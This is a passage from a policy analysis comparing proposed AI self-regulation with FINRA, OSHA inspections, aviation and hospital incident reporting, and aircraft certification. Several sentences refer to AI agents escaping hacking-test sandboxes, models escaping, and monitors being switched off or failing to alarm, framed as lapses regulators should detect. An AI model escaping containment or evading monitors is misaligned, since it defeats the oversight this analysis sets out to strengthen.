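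These figures include some complaints that firms settled to avoid the cost of fighting them, and leave out misconduct that nobody noticed. They also can't show how many advisers behaved well because they feared a record. Still, they are a reason to doubt that publicity can replace penalties. A public register of AI companies' safety lapses would help a bank that checks it before choosing a supplier, but a careless supplier could still sell to customers who don't check.

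### Erased records

Brokers can ask to have a customer's complaint erased from BrokerCheck, for example because it was false. Arbitrators decide these requests, and for years they often heard only the broker's side. Customers who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing, and some had agreed not to object.

*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had succeeded in getting a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. That is lower than the fivefold figure for advisers with a record, so arbitrators may have removed some false complaints, but they clearly also removed many that would have warned later customers.

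FINRA tightened the process in 2023. Three specially trained arbitrators must now all agree, and state regulators can take part and object. An AI incident register would need similar rules, since a developer has far more money than a broker to spend on contesting an entry.

A regulator can bar people only from work it oversees, so some brokers can continue in related work without erasing their records. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found that people who left FINRA's jurisdiction with poor records often went on selling insurance or financial advice under other regulators.

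### From Hassabis's essay to the stalled order

In April 2026, a contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposed a FINRA for AI, and Google adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more influential version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund.

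The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. At first, their developers would voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis mentions no fines, suspensions or expulsions. A developer whose model failed the mandatory review couldn't release it in the United States, but the plan wouldn't punish a developer for a careless test before submitting the model. The attack on Hugging Face began at that stage, and OpenAI disclosed it a week after Hassabis published the essay.

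Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency closer to the aviation regulator that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body, as it does FINRA.

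The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the administration's draft executive order to create the organization had stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, 李 (2026) attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

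The three companies now plan to launch a body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would operate without government oversight, set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers haven't been set out. The plan borrows from FINRA but has no equivalent of the SEC, which had to discipline FINRA's predecessor for failing to discipline dealers.

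### The September accord

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the steps in it are voluntary. Each company would:

- set up "robust internal controls";
- have its own staff check whether the controls work;
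- hire an independent external auditor to check them too;
- form a board committee to review both sets of findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). But the accord sets no penalties and says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

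The task force Trump created to follow up the accord adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

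The accord gained deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

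| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first, but later to deploy models in the US | No | No |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody outside the industry | A White House task force |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails | None announced | None |

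A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company makes it publicly. The FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, and its chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but it would find it much harder to catch one that hired an auditor and showed it very little, because the accord doesn't say what an auditor must see.

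### Objections and replies

Many critics worry about industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy specialists, compares it to credit-rating agencies taking money from the companies whose bonds they rated, a practice for which the agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which defends the FINRA model, replies that fees can pay for expensive testing without waiting for Congress, and that the government would keep the final say on what becomes binding.

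Both sides have a point, and the important difference between FINRA and the rating agencies is probably who chooses the examiner. A company that disliked one rating agency could go to another, but a brokerage can't replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator. Compulsory fees to a single regulator are therefore much safer than fees to a firm the payer can replace. In this respect, the September accord resembles the rating agencies more than FINRA, since each developer picks its own auditor.

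Secrecy is a newer problem, because a test of a frontier model might show how to build a weapon or attack a power grid, whereas a FINRA inspection has never turned up information that was itself a national security asset. The body holding such results would become a prime target for spies. Hassabis proposes that it work with federal agencies and national laboratories on these tests. A regulator can partly solve the problem in disciplinary cases by publishing the rule a company broke and the penalty it paid, without explaining how the model escaped.

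The Council on Foreign Relations piece also warns that outsiders now see models only when a developer allows it, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. A regulator that needs the developer's permission can't make surprise inspections. Hassabis's plan would partly fix this once reviews became mandatory, but only for models ready for release. A power like FINRA's to demand documents at any time would be more useful for investigating a dangerous test.

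Nobody has a settled way to measure how dangerous a model is, since models soon score highly on the benchmarks and then change after the test. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter and eventually keeping some hidden from developers. The difficulty of measuring danger is a stronger objection to approving models than to punishing lapses. FINRA can punish Lee for ignoring its questions without measuring how risky Lee is, and an AI regulator could likewise punish a developer for switching off a monitor it had promised to run.

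Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, raises a different worry in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Gadinis argues that after a Supreme Court decision in June, nearly every federal agency answers to the president, who could fire any official in charge of AI. A president might then go easy on friendly companies or punish critical ones. If Gadinis is right about the law, the SEC has the same weakness, and so would an AI regulator modeled on FINRA.

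Gadinis proposes copying accounting instead. An international board writes accounting standards that more than 140 jurisdictions now require. The board was a professional club until 2001, when its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Auditors check whether companies follow the standards. Such a board might write better rules for AI than the developers or the White House, but it couldn't punish anyone. Accounting standards have force because regulators such as the SEC can act against listed companies that ignore them, so Gadinis's plan still needs a public enforcer.

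Supporters of self-regulation have good arguments against waiting for a conventional agency. Each developer fears falling behind if it alone slows down to test, and Lawfare presents supervised self-regulation as a way to bind all developers at once. The government also lacks people who can evaluate frontier models, according to a Kevin Frazier paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But these are arguments for self-regulation under government supervision. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) allows such bodies only a narrow role beside public oversight, and the history of the NASD supports that view.

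### Expulsion from a very small club

When FINRA expels one of its thousands of members, customers can move their accounts to another brokerage, and the rest of the industry is little affected. SAFA has three founders. If they shared its costs equally, SAFA would lose a third of its budget by expelling one. The expelled company could also go on selling its models without following SAFA's rules, so it might even welcome expulsion.

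SAFA would risk violating antitrust law if it told members not to do business with an expelled developer. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from acting together to shut out a rival. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court found that the exchange had violated it by telling members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving the dealer a reason or a hearing. A statute, a fair hearing and review by a public agency would reduce the risk for SAFA, but its founders plan to operate without government oversight.

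In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. A similar federal body for AI would have to include that review from the start.

If the law made membership compulsory, expelling a large developer would be too disruptive, just as revoking its license would be. For very large firms, the securities industry has a more usable penalty, which is to bar individual executives. Gutfreund lost the right to run a brokerage, while Salomon kept its customers. An AI regulator could similarly bar an executive from overseeing model tests or running a frontier developer.

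The nuclear industry has had some success with self-regulation by a small group of companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. When operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were caught sleeping on duty, the institute sharply criticized the utility's management to its board, and the top executives soon left. But the federal nuclear regulator had already ordered the plant to shut down, which put pressure on the utility that the institute could not have applied by itself.

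### What developers tell investors

Securities law already prohibits AI companies from misleading the people who buy their shares. The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2025 it acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice assistant for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its technology eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It had also failed to disclose that it initially used another company's technology. The SEC ordered Presto not to violate the law again but imposed no fine.

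An AI developer could make the same mistake about safety by telling investors that it monitored every dangerous test when it didn't. The SEC could compare the statement with the company's records, much as officials compared Cruise's reports with the video. The SEC doesn't always have to prove intent, because the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough under some of the rules on selling securities. Those rules also apply to private sales, so they cover OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

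Going public adds to the pressure. A listed company must publish regular reports, its top executives must personally certify them, and ordinary shareholders can sue if the reports are misleading. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price after a safety scandal would cost shareholders $20 billion, or 20,000 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which also delays its duties to publish and certify reports.

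The same prospectus warned that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings help protect a company from later claims that it hid the danger, but the protection is limited. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a serious security flaw in its social network but still described security failures in later filings as a future risk. A developer might face the same argument if it warns that its models "could" escape when they have already done so.

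Securities law has a large gap, however, because a company generally has to correct or disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. A break-in that costs a trillion-dollar company a few million dollars may not meet that standard. A near miss that cost nothing is often the best evidence of a coming disaster, but a developer can usually leave it out of its reports to shareholders without misleading them about the value of their shares.

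## Experiments and natural experiments on fines, inspections and incident reporting

Researchers can test whether a penalty makes people more careful by imposing it on some people and not on similar others. Disciplinary records alone can't show this, because nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without the penalty. In a natural experiment, a lottery, a cutoff or the start date of a new law determines who faces the penalty. AI laws are too new for such studies, so the evidence comes from day-care centers, factories, airlines and hospitals.

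### The day-care fine

Private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten centers over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centers chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for coming ten or more minutes late, and these centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four never introduced a fine.

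| Late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Becker's model predicts that the fine would reduce lateness, because it made being late more expensive and the teachers saw every late parent, so detection was almost certain.

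Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't rule out either. The first is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something drastic, such as losing the child's place. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the centers withdrew the fine. The second is that parents had tried not to take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but felt free to buy the extra time once it had a price. The price was also fair, since a babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

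The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein didn't trust the data. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he hadn't been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centers with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including permission for him to call the managers. Lateness rose again after the fine was introduced, most of all in families that had often been late before.

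Other attempts have given mixed results. People who answered online surveys about the same situation said a fine would make them late less often. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task that left a partner with extra work if they failed to do it. Fines payable to the partner made no difference on average, because selfish people did the task more often and considerate people did it less often. When the fine went to the experimenter, the considerate people did the task more often than before. They apparently saw a payment to the partner as compensation that settled the matter, and a payment to someone else as a punishment.

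*Fee vs Fine*, another laboratory study, gave participants the chance to take money. A fee they had to pay beforehand reduced the total taken, while an equal fine afterward had no significant effect. If penalties backfire because they act as a price, the fee should have worked less well than the fine. The day-care result is therefore probably real, but it doesn't hold for every small penalty.

### When a low cap becomes a price

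California's $1 million cap is small for a large developer, as the 10-shekel day-care fine was for most parents. But California's fines go to the state, which made a payment feel more like a punishment in the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues. A large company may also have fewer scruples that a fine could weaken, since its lawyers would have compared the cost of complying with the penalty anyway. The engineers who run the company's tests do have scruples, but the law doesn't fine them.

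The information effect is the more serious worry. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety promises couldn't know how the state would respond. Now it knows the penalty is capped at $1 million, and if it expects nothing worse, that is the price of skipping a precaution. California's suit against OpenAI weakens this effect because it relies on older laws that let a judge order the company to change how it works. A developer can't treat the cap as the full price while such suits remain possible.

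A penalty that grows with the offense is harder to treat as a flat price. Gneezy and Rustichini say that many American day-care centers charge large late fees that rise with every minute, and that few parents there seem to be late, though the researchers hadn't measured this. New York and Illinois triple their maximum penalty after the first violation, but even the higher maximum can become a price if no heavier sanction can follow.

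### Inspections by lottery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose "flea-bite fines" Ayres and Braithwaite criticized, inspects American workplaces and can order employers to remove dangers. Its inspectors go mostly where people get hurt, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would make inspections look harmful.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) uses records from 1996 to 2006 to study workplaces in high-injury industries that California's inspectors had picked at random. It compares 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had not had a random inspection. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Sales, employment and the firms' chances of survival didn't change detectably.

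The study wasn't quite a randomized trial. Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they had to match comparison workplaces themselves, by industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on their list. For these reasons, a review by the US Department of Labor, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence "moderate".

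The same researchers later studied a larger and cleaner case of random selection, in which OSHA chose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. The study covered 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded it, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not chosen. Among workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the drop was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

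That estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, since an effect at least as large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. It was also probably too low, because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. It also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

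OSHA put workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff on its main inspection list. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it and found that inspections reduced injuries by about 20%. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and the effect disappeared in data from 2007 alone. Li and Singleton say most earlier studies had found little or no effect.

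Overall, the evidence suggests that one inspection prevents a modest share of injuries at low cost. The fines alone are unlikely to explain this, since the average OSHA inspection between 2009 and 2013 led to penalties of only about $4,600. Unlike the day-care centers, an inspector also tells the employer what is wrong and may return to check whether it has changed.

### One press release and 210 inspections

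In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). It didn't announce this cutoff, so employers couldn't aim to stay just under it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was probably no more careless than one with a $39,000 penalty, but was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this arbitrary feature of the rules to study how other employers reacted. When OSHA publicized one facility's violations, later inspections of facilities in the same industry within about three miles found 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but was still present at 31 miles. An earlier draft with the same title (Johnson, 2017) found no effect on other industries at any distance. Serious accidents also seemed to fall, but they were so rare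 that this estimate is much less certain.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspects about 311 facilities in the same industry within 31 miles and finds about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the facility's next inspection. Multiplying 311 by 30% and dividing by 48% gives 194, close to Johnson's figure, which presumably comes from less rounded numbers.

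The drop in violations is solid evidence that publicity works, but the figure of 210 is a rough conversion of that drop. It depends heavily on how far the effect is assumed to reach. The 2017 draft counted only the 20 or so inspections within three miles and arrived at "at least 40". The figure also depends on the 48%, which is the high end of the earlier study's range. Using the low end, 28%, would raise the total to about 330.

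Employers feared publicity mainly because of how other people might react. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that compliance improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. Customers can also react, and Duke Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release. It also quotes Johnson, who cites a former head of OSHA as saying that company lawyers reported their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

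Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, doubts that press releases can have such far-reaching effects, because too many other things influence safety. He also objected that an employer with many small violations would escape publicity. The Trump administration ended the policy. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, releases stayed online after OSHA's accusations had been overturned, and employers who felt the damage was already done were less willing to settle.

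### Immunity for pilots

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing clearance near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worries them, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their certificates, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes names before sharing a report and has no power to punish anyone.

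A pilot who files a report within ten days also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it isn't available to a pilot the FAA has found in violation in the past five years. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, complete forgiveness removes deterrence, but these exclusions preserve most of it, because a pilot who flew too low by mistake gained no savings from the violation.

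The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 100,000 a year before the pandemic, roughly a twentyfold increase. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the same decades, so flying can't have become 20 times as dangerous. More people were flying, more crews knew about the system, and radar and software had become better at catching errors, which gave pilots a stronger reason to file for immunity. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is.

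Researchers also cannot tell how many accidents the system has prevented, because immunity began nationwide all at once, leaving no comparison group, and aircraft, training and air traffic control improved at the same time.

### Protected reports in hospitals

Denmark applied a similar idea to hospitals in 2004. Its patient safety law requires staff to report adverse events and near misses, and protects them from discipline or prosecution as a result of the report. A doctor can still face a case that starts from other evidence, such as a patient's complaint. The annual number of reports grew from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a decade later. Much of the growth came from extending the law to family doctors, pharmacies and municipal care in 2010 and to patients and relatives in 2011. As in aviation, the number of reports can't show whether care became safer.

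Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors, but they had the highest recorded error rates. Nurses in those units felt able to talk about mistakes, while nurses in some of the others feared blame and hid them. A regulator that punished the units with the most recorded errors would probably have punished the best ones. The study shows how this can happen, but eight units are too few to show how often it does.

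Only an independent count of errors can show whether incident reports reflect candor or carelessness. The US health department's inspector general made such a count by reviewing Medicare patients' records from October 2008. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that the hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events identified in that review. For most of the rest, staff hadn't thought they needed to report the event. Immunity doesn't help in such cases, but a clear list of reportable events might.

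### Data breach notices

Companies that lose customers' personal data receive no such protection. California's notification law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003 and requires them to tell the people affected. Other states copied it in different years, which created a natural experiment. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity theft before and after each state's law, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

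An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no significant effect, so the result is rather fragile. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because people who receive a breach notice may watch their accounts more closely and complain about thefts they would otherwise have missed. If so, the true reduction is larger than the estimate. The study also can't separate the effect of companies improving their security from that of customers freezing their credit after a warning. Either effect would be a good reason for the duty to notify, but only improved security would show that disclosure works as a sanction.

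### Punishment against candor

Public disclosure makes sense after an incident has exposed outsiders to harm, while confidentiality makes more sense for near misses. People exposed by a data breach need to know about it to protect themselves, and thieves or customers may reveal it anyway. Companies report breaches even though doing so brings bad publicity and lawsuits. A near miss in the air has harmed nobody, and often only the crew knows about it. Pilots report because the FAA promises not to punish them.

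The press release study fits this, because OSHA publicized what its own inspectors had found. If it had publicized what employers admitted, they would have had good reason to admit less. An AI regulator could publish the lapses it discovers and keep confidential the near misses that developers report promptly. It should still punish false or incomplete reports, as regulators did with Cruise, because otherwise a company could claim protection while leaving out the worst part.

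The evidence on small fines conflicts. A ten-shekel fine made parents less careful, but OSHA's inspections made workplaces safer even though the fines were small. This may be because inspectors could return and impose more fines, or because an inspection involves much more than a fine. No study has tested the inspections and the fines separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement the fines caused.

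### From 13,251 workplaces to a handful of labs

Researchers could barely detect the effect of inspections even with a sample of 13,251 workplaces, so a regulator that randomly inspected two of six frontier developers would learn almost nothing from comparing their accidents with those of the other four. Having so few developers also makes it difficult to keep incident reports anonymous. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but any AI company would recognize a report about 700 agents escaping from a hacking test, even if it omitted OpenAI's name.

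A company can reduce common accidents without reducing its risk of rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe. Inspectors of AI companies could make a similar mistake if they took a fall in bad chatbot advice as proof that hacking tests were secure. They would do better to count the near misses closest to a catastrophe, such as agents leaving a sandbox or monitors failing to raise an alarm.

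AI differs most from workplace safety and aviation in who holds the evidence. An OSHA inspector can see a missing guardrail, and radar records an aircraft flying at the wrong height whether or not the pilot reports it. The records of an AI test usually stay inside the company, so a promise of leniency without inspections might produce very few reports.

Individual engineers could also report, as pilots do, but the FAA's offer to pilots wouldn't attract them. A pilot discloses something the government doesn't know and in return keeps a certificate it could otherwise suspend. An AI engineer has no such certificate and is more likely to fear the employer than the government, so protection against dismissal would matter more than immunity from government penalties.

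The press release results might transfer better to deployers than to developers. News of the Hugging Face attack spread worldwide without a regulator's help, so an official announcement would have added little publicity. But a hospital might well check its own AI tools after reading that a regulator had fined a neighboring hospital for carelessness. Publicity might also affect developers through their staff, who can be hard to replace and so have some of the bargaining power that unions gave factory workers.

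Because there are few developers, a regulator could choose tests at random instead of companies. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 hacking tests a year, and inspectors demand the full records of 100 chosen at random. If five of those ran without the monitors the lab had promised, about 50 of the 1,000 probably did, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be 20 or 100. The inspectors could then compare this estimate with the number of such failures the lab had reported on its own. Reporting 45 would suggest that the lab was being candid, but if it had reported only two, the inspectors would have reason to ask it to explain the gap.

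## Case histories of suspended and withdrawn certificates

Many companies hire a private inspector and receive a certificate if they pass. In theory, an AI company can lose such a certificate, but no AI company is publicly known to have lost one over a safety lapse. The best case histories come from aircraft and breast implants.

### The chain of certification

One body writes a standard, a certifier checks whether companies meet it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Anthropic (2025) announced that it had been certified to this standard by Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Britain's accreditation body is UKAS. Certifiers now have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as extra rules on competence and rigor for those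 who audit AI management.

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certificate covers a company's management system, not its products or services. If a lab's procedures require a manager to assess the risk of every hacking test, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and reads a sample of the assessments, but doesn't try to break out of the test's sandbox.

Such certificates normally last three years, with a shorter "surveillance" audit each year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The private firm that issues the certificate runs a small enforcement pyramid. If an auditor finds a serious failure, the company gets a deadline to fix it and risks suspension if it misses the deadline. According to BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification*, a suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, and if the company still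 doesn't solve the problem, the certificate is withdrawn or reduced in scope.

No law requires companies to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification to sell AI, so a company that loses its certificate mainly risks losing contracts. When Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door locks and readers, earned the certificate, Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, wrote that it might ease procurement checks in government, healthcare and finance. The think tank CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark and lists OpenAI among the holders, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three other frameworks for its enterprise products and not ISO/IEC 42001. If OpenAI does sell to large companies without the certificate, losing it can't be much of a threat to a developer that size. Insurers could add pressure by making coverage depend on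 a valid certificate, as aircraft policies commonly do with airworthiness.

A certifier can lose its accreditation too. Under UKAS's *Sanctions*, the certifier must then stop issuing accredited certificates, but those it has already issued normally stay valid unless it issued them incorrectly. UKAS names the certifier but keeps the reason confidential. According to its quarterly counts, UKAS imposed nine full suspensions and nine full withdrawals on certifiers from January 2020 to September 2026, across all standards. In the United States, ANAB lists nearly 80 withdrawals since 2020. Almost all were voluntary, and only one entry mentions nonconformity.

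### Europe's notified bodies

The EU AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. Most of these systems are part of products that already need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants can do its own assessment. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra don't need a certificate.

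A notified body examines the company's quality system and the product's technical file. The certificate it issues lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for stand-alone systems. If the system stops meeting the rules, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline. The company can appeal. Losing this certificate is a much heavier sanction than losing ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because the company can't lawfully sell the system in the EU without it.

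Nobody can yet suspend or withdraw a certificate under the EU's high-risk AI rules, which lawmakers postponed in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national systems of assessment. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, according to the law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and AI in medical devices has until August 2028. Even this schedule may be tight. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, warns in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that authorities may not be able to start designating assessors until early 2027.

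### The Boeing 737 MAX

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each design, and every finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to them, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

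The MAX had a new program called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended it to lower speeds. The manuals didn't explain MCAS, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. In a simulator, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong, and called the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

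On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, during a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on March 11, the EU on March 12, and the FAA on March 13.

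The FAA's order banned flights but left the type certificate in place. The ban lasted 20 months, and the FAA lifted it in November 2020 on several conditions:

- MCAS had to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never overpower the pilots.
- Airlines had to install the new software, separate some wiring and test-fly each stored plane.
- Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.
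- FAA inspectors, not Boeing's staff, would issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX.

The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The SEC later fined the company $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, for misleading investors about the plane's safety. The grounding cost about 100 times as much as the company's civil fine.

Boeing had already lost its power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX when a panel blew out of a nearly new one in flight in January 2024. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day and soon capped Boeing's production. Boeing regained part of its certification power only in September 2025. The loss of certification power and the production cap are useful models for AI, because a regulator could take back a developer's right to approve its own tests, or limit its operations, without closing the company.

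### The PIP breast implants

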